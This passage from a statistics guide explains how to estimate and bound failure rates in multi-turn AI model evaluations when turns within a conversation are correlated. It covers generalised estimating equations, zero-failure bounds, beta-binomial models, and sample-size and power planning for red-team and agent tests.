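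*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a later UK AISI tool that uses a similar Bayesian model to end a test once the estimates are precise enough. The tool requires that the order of observations within a group carry no information. Turns affected by carry-over violate this condition, though separate conversations can meet it. When the measured rate is below 1%, the tool multiplies the interval's width by five before deciding whether to stop, because stopping early could miss rare events.

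*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses a conventional framework rather than a Bayesian one, although it acknowledges that one of the intervals it recommends is evidence in favour of the Bayesian approach. It considers the lack of any measure of uncertainty a much greater danger than the choice between the two approaches.

### Generalised estimating equations

Like a multilevel model, *generalised estimating equations* (GEE) allow predictors such as turn number, but they describe the average failure rate directly, without estimating how conversations vary around it. The tester chooses a *working correlation*, a guess at how the turns of a conversation are related, such as an equal correlation between all pairs. The software uses this guess to weight the data, then computes clustered standard errors, which are valid with many conversations even if the guess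 is wrong. In the invented test, GEE without predictors gives a failure rate of 5% and the same standard error as the clustered formula, 1.28 percentage points.

GEE coefficients have a different meaning from those of a multilevel model. If a longer system prompt doubled the odds of failure in every conversation, the average failure rate would rise from about 5.5% to 8.8%, using the values fitted to the invented test. A multilevel model would give an odds ratio of 2, for the change within each conversation. GEE would give a ratio of only 1.7, for the change in the odds of the average rate. Both would be right, but the smaller ratio is the one to use for predicting the total number of bad replies.

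Generalized estimating equations (GEE) do not require normally distributed random intercepts, but with few conversations they have the same weaknesses as clustered standard errors. They also fail under separation, as any logistic regression does. For estimating a single failure rate, they have no advantage over the simpler clustered formula. A multilevel model is worth its extra assumptions when the tester wants to compare sources of variation, estimate the risk in particular scenarios or predict how often new conversations will fail.

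Carry-over is a particular problem for a multilevel model that has only random intercepts. A random intercept raises or lowers the risk equally at every turn of a conversation, so it implies the same correlation between any two turns, however far apart they are. If the correlation fades with distance, the model can still give a reasonable interval for the overall rate in 25-turn conversations, because the intercept captures the average correlation. But it will underestimate how much information longer conversations would add.

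A regression with only a random intercept can also understate the uncertainty about changes during a conversation. In the earlier comparison of the first half of each conversation with the second, carry-over made the true standard error about 1.7 times the naive one. The random-intercept regression would give a standard error slightly below the naive one, because it assumes that everything the turns share cancels out. The tester can add a term for correlation that fades as turns get further apart, if the software allows it, or use GEE, whose clustered standard errors also account for this correlation.

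## When few or no failures are seen

The methods described so far estimate dependence from how failures are distributed across conversations, so they need some failures. Suppose the tester repeats the invented test on a newer model, again with 40 conversations of 25 turns, and none of the 1,000 turns fails. The estimated failure rate is zero, and so is the naive standard error, as Bowyer and colleagues point out for small benchmarks. The clustered standard error is also zero, and every bootstrap sample has no failures. All three methods therefore give an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the model cannot fail.

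### The exact bound and the rule of three

A clean test does rule out high failure rates. If turns were independent and each failed with probability *p*, all *n* turns would succeed with probability (1−*p*)^*n*. For 1,000 turns, this is 37% at a failure rate of 0.1% but only 0.004% at a rate of 1%. The 95% upper bound *U* is the rate at which a clean test would have a probability of exactly 5%:

$$(1-U)^n = 0.05 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

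For 1,000 independent turns, *U* is 0.30%. The formula is the zero-failure case of the Clopper-Pearson interval.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1−*U*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *U* is small, ln(1−*U*) is close to −*U*, so *U* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the *rule of three*. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand discussed it in a 1983 medical paper, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?", although *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule back to 1975. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that surgeons apply the rule to reported complication rates of zero when the group has more than 30 patients. For 30 patients, the rule gives 10%, and the exact bound is 9.5%.

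The 0.30% is a one-sided bound. Software that computes a two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so it gives an upper limit of 0.37% for the same data.

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) warns that such a bound does not give a probability for the true rate or predict that the next test will have no failures. It also requires the tester to fix the size of the test in advance. If the true rate is 1%, a test of 299 independent trials has a 5% chance of showing no failures. A tester who runs up to three such tests, discarding any that fail, has a 14% chance of getting one with no failures.

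### A bound that needs only independent conversations

The 0.30% figure assumes that the 1,000 turns are independent, which the tester has no reason to believe. It is safer to use the 40 conversations as the sample. Putting *n* = 40 into the exact formula gives 7.2%, so the tester can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 7.2% of conversations of this kind contain a failure. This holds however strongly the turns within a conversation depend on one another.

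Lowering this bound below 1% takes 299 conversations without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. Lowering it below 0.1% takes 2,995. These numbers are the same for conversations of any length, but the bound applies only to conversations as long as the tested ones. A model with no failures in 299 five-turn conversations may still fail often in 50-turn conversations.

The conversations must also be independent of each other. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) makes the same point about invoice-reading software, where errors on several invoices from one supplier's template are not separate trials. If the 40 clean conversations came from eight scenarios that represent many others, the tester has eight trials. The bound is then 31%, and it applies to the share of scenarios that would produce at least one failure in five conversations.

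### From conversations back to turns

The per-turn rate *p* depends on how many conversations contain a failure and on how many failures those conversations have. With *m* turns per conversation,

$$p = \frac{q\,a}{m}$$

where *q* is the per-conversation failure rate and *a* is the average number of failures in a conversation that has any. A clean test limits *q* to 7.2% but provides no information about *a*. If failing conversations have only one failure each, the per-turn rate is below 0.29%. If they fail at all 25 turns, the per-turn rate could be as high as 7.2%.

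The ICC is undefined when there are no failures, because both mean squares in the analysis of variance are zero and the estimate becomes zero divided by zero. Programs handle this in different ways. In *Comparative safety profiles of dupilumab and nemolizumab in prurigo nodularis*, a comparison of two skin treatments, one model for clustered data failed to converge where no adverse events had occurred.

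The tester could borrow the ICC of 0.105 from the earlier test. The simplest way to use it is to replace the 1,000 turns with the effective sample size of 284, which gives a bound of 1.05%. The beta-binomial model mentioned earlier gives a different answer from the same ICC. Its beta distribution has two parameters, *α* and *β*, and turns are independent given their conversation's failure probability. *Performance of several types of beta-binomial models* sets out the model for medical studies, where each study is a cluster. The average failure rate and the ICC are

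$$p = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta} \qquad\qquad \rho = \frac{1}{\alpha+\beta+1}$$

An ICC of 0.105 therefore means that *α* + *β* is 8.52. Each clean turn makes it more likely that the conversation is one of the safer ones, so the chance of failure at the next turn drops. After *j* clean turns it is *α*/(*α*+*β*+*j*), and the chance that a whole conversation is clean is the product of the chances of success at each turn:

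$$P(\text{clean}) = \prod_{j=0}^{m-1}\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta+j}\right)$$

Forty clean conversations have a probability of 5% if each is clean with probability 92.8%. Solving for *α* gives 0.053, and dividing by 8.52 gives a per-turn bound of 0.62%.

Under this model, the first turn of a clean conversation counts as one independent turn, the tenth as about half of one and the 25th as about a quarter. All 25 turns together count as 12 independent ones, whereas dividing 25 by the design effect gives only 7.1.

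### Why the two bounds differ

The design effect describes the variance of the failure rate, and a conversation with ten failures adds far more to that variance than ten conversations with one failure each. The chance of a test with no failures depends only on how common failing conversations are, so a conversation with ten failures counts no more than one with a single failure. When failures are rare in the beta-binomial model, more than half of the failing conversations have exactly one failure, and a few have many. Those few account for much of the ICC, but the average is only about two failures per failing conversation. Using the effective sample size amounts to assuming the average is about 3.6.

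The earlier test supports the larger number. Its 14 failing conversations averaged 3.6 failures each, and none had exactly one. A beta-binomial model with the same failure rate and ICC predicts about seven conversations with exactly one failure. If the newer model's failures bunch in the same way, 1.05% is the more reasonable bound.

It is also close to the highest bound that an ICC of 0.105 allows. If *T* is the number of failures in a conversation, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality requires *q* to be at least the squared mean of *T* divided by the mean of *T*². The design effect determines the mean of *T*². With *q* at 7.2%, the per-turn rate cannot exceed about 1.1%, whatever the distribution of *T*.

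A wrong ICC can matter more than the choice between the two methods:

| Assumed ICC | Bound from effective sample size | Bound from beta-binomial model |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 0.05 | 0.66% | 0.46% |
| 0.105 | 1.05% | 0.62% |
| 0.16 | 1.44% | 0.78% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 7.2% | 7.2% |

The rows for ICCs of 0.05 and 0.16 use the ends of the rough interval from the earlier test, but that range may be too narrow for a newer model. If its developer has fixed the ordinary errors but not a rare breakdown in which every reply in a conversation is bad, the remaining failures have an ICC near 1, and only the 7.2% upper bound is safe.

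### How much a clean red-team test can prove

Kaur examines clean results in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. In the main argument, Kaur compares a given failure rate with half that rate to see how strongly a clean result favours the lower one. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so there it is very weak evidence. A model that fails on 0.1% of such prompts would still pass all 520 in 59% of tests.

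Kaur concludes that current test sets are large enough for common failures but much too small for rare ones. Seven of the eight sets in the paper have at least the 299 prompts needed to bound the failure rate at 1%, but even the largest, with 2,100 prompts, is too small to bound it at 0.1%. These calculations treat prompts as approximately independent.

The paper also makes the surprising claim that, with 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure whenever the higher of the two rates is above about 0.13%. The arithmetic is right, but calling this "outweighing" a failure is misleading at the 1% rate Kaur uses as an example, because both results favour the lower rate. A model with a 1% rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure favours the lower rate by about seven to one. A single failure favours the higher rate only when that rate is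 below about 0.27%.

Kaur's advice on what to count is more useful for people who test conversations. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the previous reply, has run one trial and must start over to run a second. By this rule, 40 adaptive conversations of 25 turns each count as at most 40 trials. If the expert carries lessons from one conversation into the next, all 40 may count as a single trial.

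### Does clustering always make a clean result more likely?

Kaur states in the section on clustering that any positive ICC "strictly raises" the probability of seeing no failures. This is true of the beta-binomial model and any other model in which each conversation has its own failure probability and its turns are otherwise independent. A few risky conversations can then account for many of the failures, so more of the other conversations have none than if turns were independent.

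A positive ICC doesn't always make clean runs more common than they would be if turns were independent. Suppose an agent fails once, at the same difficult step, in 39 of 40 runs, and breaks down in the remaining run and fails 11 times. This gives 50 failures in 1,000 turns, as in the original invented test, and an ICC of 0.04. No run is clean, but 28% would be if turns were independent. The run with 11 failures makes the average correlation positive, even though the failure at the difficult step keeps the other runs from being clean.

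For rare failures, the exception hardly matters. Each conversation with a failure has at least one failed turn, so *q* cannot be larger than 25*p*, the expected number of failed turns per conversation. After 40 clean conversations, the bound on the per-turn rate therefore can't fall below 7.2%/25, or 0.29%. Dependence can lower the naive bound of 0.30% by only about a hundredth of a percentage point, though it can raise it a great deal.

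### Reading published results

In the Claude 2 test described earlier, four of 328 prompts produced a bad response. Treating the prompts as independent, Kaur gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce at least one bad response in five samples. Users, however, receive single responses.

According to the model card, about half of the sampled responses to one of the four prompts were bad. If that means two or three out of five, then between 5 and 18 of the 1,640 responses were bad, a per-response rate between 0.3% and 1.1%. Kaur warns in the same section that test prompts often come from shared templates. If several of the 328 did, the interval for prompts is probably too narrow.

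*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looks at other zero or near-zero results that AI developers have published. One from OpenAI comes from repeated attempts at a single task. One from Anthropic counts tasks, each scored as a success if at least one of 30 attempts succeeded. A Gemini report uses a similar definition, with 5 to 30 attempts depending on the task. None of these counts can be used directly as the number of independent trials in the rule of three. Some reports also give "0%" without a denominator or a rounding rule, and four events in 1,000 trials would round to 0% too.

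### A few failures, all in one conversation

A test with a few failures can be as hard to analyse as one with none. Suppose the newer model fails at five of the 1,000 turns, all in the same conversation. That conversation has a failure rate of 20%, the other 39 have a rate of zero, and the overall rate is 0.5%.

The clustered standard error is also exactly 0.5 percentage points, because the standard error always equals the estimate when conversations are equally long and only one has failures. With the usual correction for few clusters, the interval always runs from about −1 times to 3 times the estimate, here from −0.5% to 1.5%. Kott, Andersson and Nerman (2001), in *Two-Sided Coverage Intervals for Small Proportions Based on Survey Data*, describe the same anomaly in surveys, where intervals include negative rates. The upper end is a worse problem, because with a single failure in the whole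 test it would be 0.3%, lower than the 1.05% upper limit that the effective sample size gave for no failures at all.

Bootstrapping whole conversations avoids negative rates, but about 36% of the samples contain no failures because they omit the failing conversation. The other samples include it at least once, so their failure rates can only be multiples of 0.5%. No sample can contain a conversation with two failures or 25 failures, because the original test had no such conversation.

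| Method | What it estimates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---:|
| Clopper-Pearson, turns as independent | Per-turn rate | 0.16% to 1.2% |
| Clustered standard error | Per-turn rate | −0.5% to 1.5% |
| Bootstrap of conversations | Per-turn rate | 0% to 1.5% |
| Clopper-Pearson with effective sample size | Per-turn rate | 0.01% to 2.8% |
| Beta-binomial, ICC fixed at 0.105, uniform prior | Per-turn rate | 0.05% to 1.2% |
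| Clopper-Pearson on conversations | Per-conversation rate | 0.06% to 13.2% |

The last row is the most dependable because it requires only that the conversations be independent. It counts one conversation of 40 as having a failure and ignores how many failures that conversation had. The Wilson interval is 0.4% to 12.9%. It is an approximation, but Bowyer and colleagues prefer it because Clopper-Pearson tends to be too wide.

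The fourth row uses a survey method, the modified exact interval that Graubard and Korn (1998) proposed for clustered data with few positive results in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*. *Confidence Intervals for Proportions Estimated from Complex Sample Designs*, by Gray, Haslett and Kuzmicich, describes the method as dividing the sample size by the estimated design effect. That estimate is 5.0 here, so the five failures in 1,000 turns become about one failure in 199. The formula also works with fractions, despite Kaur's objection to them. A more serious problem is that the design effect comes from one bad conversation. If that conversation had only one failure, the estimate would be 1.0, and the method would treat all 1,000 turns as independent.

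Franco, Little and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*, tested this approach with several types of interval. With clustered data and a simple estimate of the design effect, all of them had coverage below the stated level, mainly because the effective sample size was uncertain. Coverage improved when the team estimated the design effect from a model with a common ICC. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. But they excluded samples with an estimated variance of zero, so their results do not cover tests without failures.

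The beta-binomial interval in the fifth row depends heavily on the ICC, which is fixed at 0.105. At that value, five failures in one conversation give nearly the same interval as one failure. A full Bayesian analysis also estimates the ICC, starting from a prior. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of clustered benchmark questions, only a Bayesian beta-binomial model had the right coverage at every sample size. But they drew the simulated data from the same distributions the model used as priors, which favours the Bayesian method.

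Those priors also assume strong clustering, with a 50% chance that the ICC is above 0.59. For the clean test of 40 conversations, they give a one-sided 95% bound of about 4% for the per-turn rate, several times the bounds based on an ICC of 0.105. Because the data contain no failures, the prior for the ICC largely determines the result.

Even for a single rate, the upper bound depends on the prior. For 40 clean conversations, two common defaults, the uniform and Jeffreys priors, give upper bounds of 7.0% and 4.7% on the per-conversation rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) cites such conflicts as a reason to build the prior from what is already known. For the ICC, that means using earlier tests of similar models and showing how the bound changes across plausible values. Bayesian logistic regression needs particular care because a failure rate of zero corresponds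 to log-odds of minus infinity. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* finds that this can pull the estimate towards zero and make intervals far too narrow, so it recommends putting the prior on the rate itself.

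## How many conversations a test plan needs

Before a test, a tester can use the variance formula to calculate how many conversations are needed for a chosen margin of error. The invented test of 40 conversations measured a 5% per-turn failure rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. Suppose the tester wants the next test to measure it to within 1.5 points.

### A plan for a single failure rate

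The calculation starts with independent turns. The margin of error *d* is 1.96 standard errors, so the number of independent turns needed, *N*, is

$$N = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

With *p* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.015, this gives 811 turns, or 33 conversations of 25 turns each.

To allow for dependence, the tester multiplies *N* by the design effect and then divides by the number of turns per conversation, *m*. The number of conversations, *k*, is

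$$k = \frac{N\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}{m} = N\left[\frac{1-\rho}{m}+\rho\right]$$

With the ICC of 0.105 from the invented test, the term in brackets is 0.141 and the plan needs 115 conversations, more than three times as many as the naive calculation gives. Medical researchers plan trials on whole clinics or villages in the same way. Tu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified and Simple Sample Size Calculations for Individual or Cluster Randomized Trials*, call this the conventional approach and credit Donner and colleagues with bringing Kish's design effect into trial planning.

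Longer conversations shrink only the first term in the bracket. If each conversation has 50 turns, the tester needs 100 conversations, which is 15 fewer, but the total rises from 2,875 turns to 5,000. However long the conversations are, the plan needs at least 86 of them (811 × 0.105, rounded up).

The figure of 115 is slightly too low because it uses the multiplier 1.96 instead of the *t* distribution, which raises the requirement to 117. The assumed failure rate matters more. If the true rate is 8%, 115 conversations will give a margin of about ±1.9 points, so planning for the highest plausible rate is safer.

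If the new test will have the same design as an old one, the tester doesn't need the ICC, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of conversations. The old test had a standard error of 1.29 points from 40 conversations, and a margin of ±1.5 points requires a standard error of 0.765. The square of 1.29/0.765 is 2.84, so the new test needs 2.84 times as many conversations, which is again about 114.

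A plan for measuring the per-conversation failure rate doesn't need an ICC either, as long as the conversations are independent. Measuring a rate of 35% to within ±5 points takes 350 conversations of the chosen length. A tester who expects no failures would plan for 299 conversations, which is enough to bound the per-conversation rate at 1% if none of them fails.

### Getting an ICC from a pilot

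The number of conversations needed depends heavily on the ICC. The last column of the table shows the margin of error for 115 conversations of 25 turns at each possible value of the true ICC.

| True ICC | Conversations needed for ±1.5 points | Margin with 115 conversations |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 41 | ±0.9 |
| 0.05 | 72 | ±1.2 |
| 0.105 | 115 | ±1.5 |
| 0.16 | 158 | ±1.8 |
| 0.2 | 189 | ±1.9 |
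| 0.5 | 422 | ±2.9 |

Published ICCs vary too much to use one as a default, so the tester needs to estimate the ICC from a *pilot*, a small trial run with the same kind of scenarios, the same scoring rule and conversations of the planned length. The pilot has to consist of whole conversations, because even a thousand turns, each from a different conversation, would include no two from the same conversation and so give no information about the ICC. Miller similarly advises drawing complete clusters when using a subsample of a benchmark to estimate variances.

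If the invented test serves as the pilot, the rough interval for the ICC is 0.05 to 0.16, and the plan could need anywhere from 72 to 158 conversations. Planning for the upper end is usually wiser, because a tester who runs only 115 conversations will get a wider margin than planned if the ICC is really 0.16. Running 158 when the ICC is really 0.105 means 43 more conversations than the plan needed, but it also makes the margin slightly narrower than planned, at ±1.3 points.

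Small pilots also tend to underestimate the correlation within conversations when a few bad conversations account for much of it. A pilot of ten conversations drawn at random from the 40 would have a 56% chance of missing both of the worst two. The other 38 have a failure rate of 3.7% and an ICC of 0.061, and a plan based on those values would call for only 60 conversations.

This happened in an experiment reported in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studied an agent that stores its answers in a memory and reads them back later. In each run, the agent answered the same question up to 150 times. Each time, it read eight records from the memory and then added its answer as a new record. Five models ran on the same set of *seeds*, numbers that determined the question and the false answer planted in the memory.

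When one version of the experiment used three seeds, differences between them accounted for an estimated 2.0% of the variation in how much of the memory ended up false. With nine seeds, the estimate was 68.8%, which gives a design effect of 3.75, so the 45 runs were worth about 12 independent ones. In another version, Gemma 3 27B never ended with a mostly false memory on the first three seeds, but did on 68% of 44 new ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that they should have spent their budget on more seeds instead of more models.

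An ICC near zero can make a planning formula give absurd results. *Power-optimal allocation in multi-arm cluster randomized trials* (2026) replans a health trial in Côte d'Ivoire that had four groups. One group's estimated ICC was slightly negative, so the paper replaced it with 0.0001. The calculated optimum gave that group a thousandth of the clusters, with 4,318 people in each, because with almost no correlation one enormous cluster looks as good as many small ones. The paper notes that nobody could carry out this design directly, and suggests setting a minimum number of clusters and limits on their size.

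### Comparing two models

The *power* of a test is the probability that it will detect a difference of a given size. Suppose the tester wants 80% power to distinguish a model that fails at 5% of turns from one that fails at 8%, with separate conversations for each. The observed difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen in 80% of tests, the true difference has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.8 in total. The number of independent turns per model is therefore

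$$N = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

This gives 1,056 turns, or 43 conversations of 25 turns each. With an ICC of 0.105 for both models, the same correction as before raises the number of conversations needed to 149 per model. If the tester ran only 43 per model and analysed them correctly, the test would detect the difference about a third of the time.

Running both models on the same scenarios can reduce the number of conversations needed. Suppose that half of the ICC comes from scenarios, that each scenario raises or lowers both models' failure rates equally, and that each model has one conversation per scenario. The scenario effects then cancel in the comparison, so 94 conversations per model are enough. If the scenario effects have a correlation of only 0.5 between the models, the plan needs about 121 per model.

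Chen and colleagues measured how much it helps to compare two treatments on the same seeds. With 44 seeds, the design effect was about 3.6 for an average over their five models, but between 1.14 and 1.47 for the difference between two treatments. A tester who used 3.6 to plan the comparison would run more than twice as many seeds as necessary.

Miller gives a sample-size formula of the same form for two models that answer the same benchmark questions, with the variance of the differences between the models' scores in place of the bracket. In his example, detecting a three-point difference with 80% power takes 969 independent questions, and he concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. But the example contains the slip mentioned earlier, understating how much pairing reduces the variance. The variance of the differences should be 1/12, not 1/9, which lowers the requirement to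 727. The same slip affects his second example, which has 198 questions. Answering each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 12.9 to 6.8 points, not from 13.2 to 7.5 as he reports.

These formulas are for comparing averages, which suits scores of 0 and 1. If a judge rates replies from 1 to 10, a few extreme ratings can distort the ordinary ICC. When the planned analysis uses ranks, Tu and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary ICC with a *rank ICC*, the correlation between the ranks of two observations from the same cluster. In their simulations, the resulting design effect was a good approximation except when the rank ICC was very large. The two ICCs are identical for scores of 0 and 1, so a tester who scores turns only as passed or failed can use either.

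### A comparison that needed four times as many facts

Chen and colleagues also show how a design effect can change both the conclusion from a finished comparison and the plan for the next one. In this part of the study, the agent answered questions about 36 real facts, with ten runs per fact. Most runs ended with a memory that was either largely true or largely false. The team asked whether runs were more likely to end in between, with 35% to 50% of the memory false, when the agent had invented several new wrong answers.

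Of the 41 runs with at least five such answers, five (12.2%) ended in this middle range, compared with six (1.9%) of the 311 runs with none. The difference is 10.3 percentage points, but runs on the same fact are correlated (ICC 0.077), which gives a design effect of 1.69 with ten runs per fact. The correlation is between whole runs, not between the steps of a run, because each run has a single outcome.

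| Method | 95% interval for the difference (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| All runs independent | 0.1 to 20.4 |
| Standard error multiplied by the square root of 1.69 | −2.9 to 23.5 |
| Resampling whole facts | 0.6 to 24.1 |

The rule of thumb in the second row gives an interval that includes zero, while the resampling interval excludes it. Chen and colleagues prefer resampling because it uses the statistic they calculated. They have good reason to distrust the rule of thumb, because its design effect of 1.69 is for an average over all runs, and in a comparison some of what the runs share can cancel out. The width of the resampling interval corresponds to a design effect of only about 1.35.

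But the resampling interval excludes zero partly because it is lopsided. An interval of the same width centred on the estimate would run from −1.5 to 22.1. With only 11 runs in the middle range, neither method is very reliable, so the result is best treated as undecided. Chen and colleagues concede that one more fact like the two that supplied most of these runs would overturn the result.

They calculate that a follow-up with 80% power would need 97 runs per group if runs were independent and 164 with the design effect. They can't assign runs to the first group, because only the agent's behaviour determines which runs belong to it. About 11.6% of runs fall into that group, so getting 164 would take about 1,405 runs. At ten runs per fact, that means 141 facts, about four times as many as they had.

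This total is somewhat too high for the assumed difference, because the formula is for two groups of equal size and the second group would have more than 1,200 runs. Correcting for this lowers the total to roughly 1,200. But the calculation also treats the observed difference of 10.3 points as the true one. Differences noticed in a small sample are often overestimates, and if the true difference were half as large, the follow-up would need several times as many runs. It is safer to plan for the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

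### How long each conversation should be

Adding turns to a conversation is often cheaper than starting a new one. Let *C* be the cost of starting a conversation, such as writing a scenario or resetting an agent's computer, and *c* the cost of each turn. For a fixed margin of error, the total cost is

$$k\,(C+cm) = N\left[\frac{1-\rho}{m}+\rho\right](C+cm)$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms, and only two of them change with the length *m*. One is (1−*ρ*)*C*/*m*, which falls as conversations get longer, and the other is *ρcm*, which rises. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal:

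$$m = \sqrt{\frac{C}{c}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

If starting a conversation costs as much as 20 turns and the ICC is 0.105, the cheapest conversation length is about 13 turns. The table gives the cost of reaching ±1.5 points at different lengths, in units of the cost of one turn.

| Turns per conversation | Conversations | Total turns | Total cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 811 | 811 | 17,031 |
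| 5 | 231 | 1,155 | 5,775 |
| 13 | 141 | 1,833 | 4,653 |
| 25 | 115 | 2,875 | 5,175 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| 100 | 93 | 9,300 | 11,160 |

The total cost changes little when conversations are somewhat shorter or longer than the cheapest length, 13 turns. A plan with 10 or 20 turns per conversation costs at most 5% more, and one with 25 turns costs only 11% more. Very long conversations are wasteful, probably more so than the table shows, because the model usually has to process the whole conversation so far at every turn, which makes later turns more expensive.

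The formula assumes that failures are equally common throughout a conversation, so it is misleading when the failure of interest appears only late. In *Lost in Delusion*, the simulated users hinted at harming themselves or others only in the last four of 16 turns. A 13-turn version would have included just one of those turns. A shorter test can therefore use fewer resources simply because it omits the turns where dangerous failures would appear.

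In such cases, the cost of starting a conversation includes the early turns. Suppose a failure can occur only from turn 20 onwards. Each conversation then costs 20 units to start and another 19 to reach turn 20, so *C*/*c* is 39. If the late turns have an ICC of 0.105, the cheapest plan has about 18 of them in each conversation, for a total length of about 37 turns.

The formula also assumes that the ICC is the same at every conversation length. If the correlation between turns fades with distance, as in the first-order pattern fitted to the invented test, the plan needs about 30 conversations of 100 turns instead of 93. A tester who wants to rely on the smaller number should include some 100-turn conversations in the pilot.

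### Scenarios as a third level

When several conversations start from each scenario, and the scenarios are a sample of many possible ones, the variance of the failure rate has three parts. With *S* scenarios, *J* conversations per scenario and *m* turns per conversation, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_c^2}{SJ}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{SJm}$$

The three numerators are the variances between scenarios, between conversations from the same scenario, and between turns of the same conversation. More turns per conversation reduce only the third term, more conversations per scenario reduce the second and third, and more scenarios reduce all three.

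In the eight-scenario version of the invented test, the variances were about 0.0028, 0.0025 and 0.0427. The table uses these values with 25 turns per conversation, and uses the *t* distribution to allow for the number of scenarios.

| Scenarios | Conversations per scenario | Total conversations | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 5 | 40 | ±5.0 |
| 8 | 10 | 80 | ±4.7 |
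| 8 | 50 | 400 | ±4.5 |
| 8 | no limit | no limit | ±4.4 |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | ±2.7 |
| 40 | 2 | 80 | ±2.2 |
| 80 | 1 | 80 | ±1.9 |

With eight scenarios, running ten times as many conversations barely narrows the margin of error. Spreading the original 40 conversations over 40 scenarios nearly halves the margin, and the only extra work is writing the scenarios. To reach ±1.5 points, the tester needs about 120 scenarios with one conversation each, 84 with two each or 63 with five each. Reaching that margin takes at least 48 scenarios, however many conversations each one gets.

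If scenarios are expensive to write, the cheapest number of conversations per scenario follows from the same reasoning as the cheapest length:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of a scenario}}{\text{cost of a conversation}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_w^2/m}{\sigma_s^2}}$$

If writing a scenario costs as much as running ten conversations, this gives about four conversations per scenario, and the plan needs 66 scenarios. If writing a scenario costs no more than running a conversation, one conversation per scenario is best.

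Miller calculates the same kind of diminishing return from answering benchmark questions repeatedly. In his example, the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Answering each question twice reduces the variance by a third, answering four times reduces it by half, and answering six times reduces it by five ninths. Repetition can't reduce the variance by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

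The limit can make a goal unreachable. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a planned experiment on whether an agent's earlier steps cause its later failures. Each condition has three runs from each of two starting points in 144 tasks, for 864 runs, or six per task. With the paper's assumed ICC of 0.2 within tasks, the design effect is 2, so the runs are equivalent to 432 independent runs, within the paper's range of 400 to 550. The smallest difference the experiment could detect with 80% power is 8 to 10 percentage points. An earlier draft gave 4 to 5 points, which the paper now says does not follow from its formula.

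The plan also sets a margin of 5 points for declaring two conditions equivalent, and a test with that margin would take about 1,500 effective runs. With an ICC of 0.2, 144 tasks provide at most as much information as 720 independent runs, no matter how often they are repeated. The experiment would need at least 300 tasks, unless comparing conditions from the same starting point cancels enough of the variation. The plan includes a pilot to measure this.

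Repeated runs can be exact copies of each other. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) reports that three runs of one condition produced identical responses at a temperature of zero (temperature controls the randomness of a model's output). Those three runs provide no more information than one. In a less extreme case, Chen and colleagues accidentally ran one experiment twice with the same seeds and a temperature of zero. The models' answers were not fully reproducible, but none of the three overall results changed by more than one run in 15. Before planning many conversations per scenario, a tester should check that conversations with the same starting point differ.

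### Power by simulation

The formulas become unreliable when failures are rare, conversations vary in length, or scenarios and personas are crossed. The tester can then estimate power by simulating the whole test:

1. Take the average failure rate and the variation between scenarios and conversations from a multilevel model fitted to pilot data.
2. Choose the smallest difference between the two models that would matter.
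3. Draw random scenarios and conversations with these properties, and generate a 0 or 1 for every turn in the planned test.
4. Analyse the simulated data exactly as planned for the real data, and record whether the difference is significant.
5. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The share of significant results is the power.

The simulated tests are independent of one another, so the ordinary formula gives the margin of error for the estimated power. With 1,000 repetitions and a power near 80%, it is about ±2.5 percentage points. The tester should also repeat the simulation with no difference between the models. If clearly more than 5% of those results are significant, the planned analysis produces too many false alarms, and a high power estimate from it means little.

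A simulation's results depend on the assumptions of the model behind it. In the multilevel model fitted to the invented test, doubling the odds of failure raised the average rate from 5.5% to 8.8%. That difference is slightly larger than the one between 5% and 8%, and on its own it would make 149 conversations per model more than enough. But the fitted model also implies higher ICCs, 0.23 and 0.28 for the two language models instead of 0.105. With these values, the calculated power of 149 conversations per model is about 56%, and reaching 80% would take about 264. A simulation from the same fitted model should give a similar answer.

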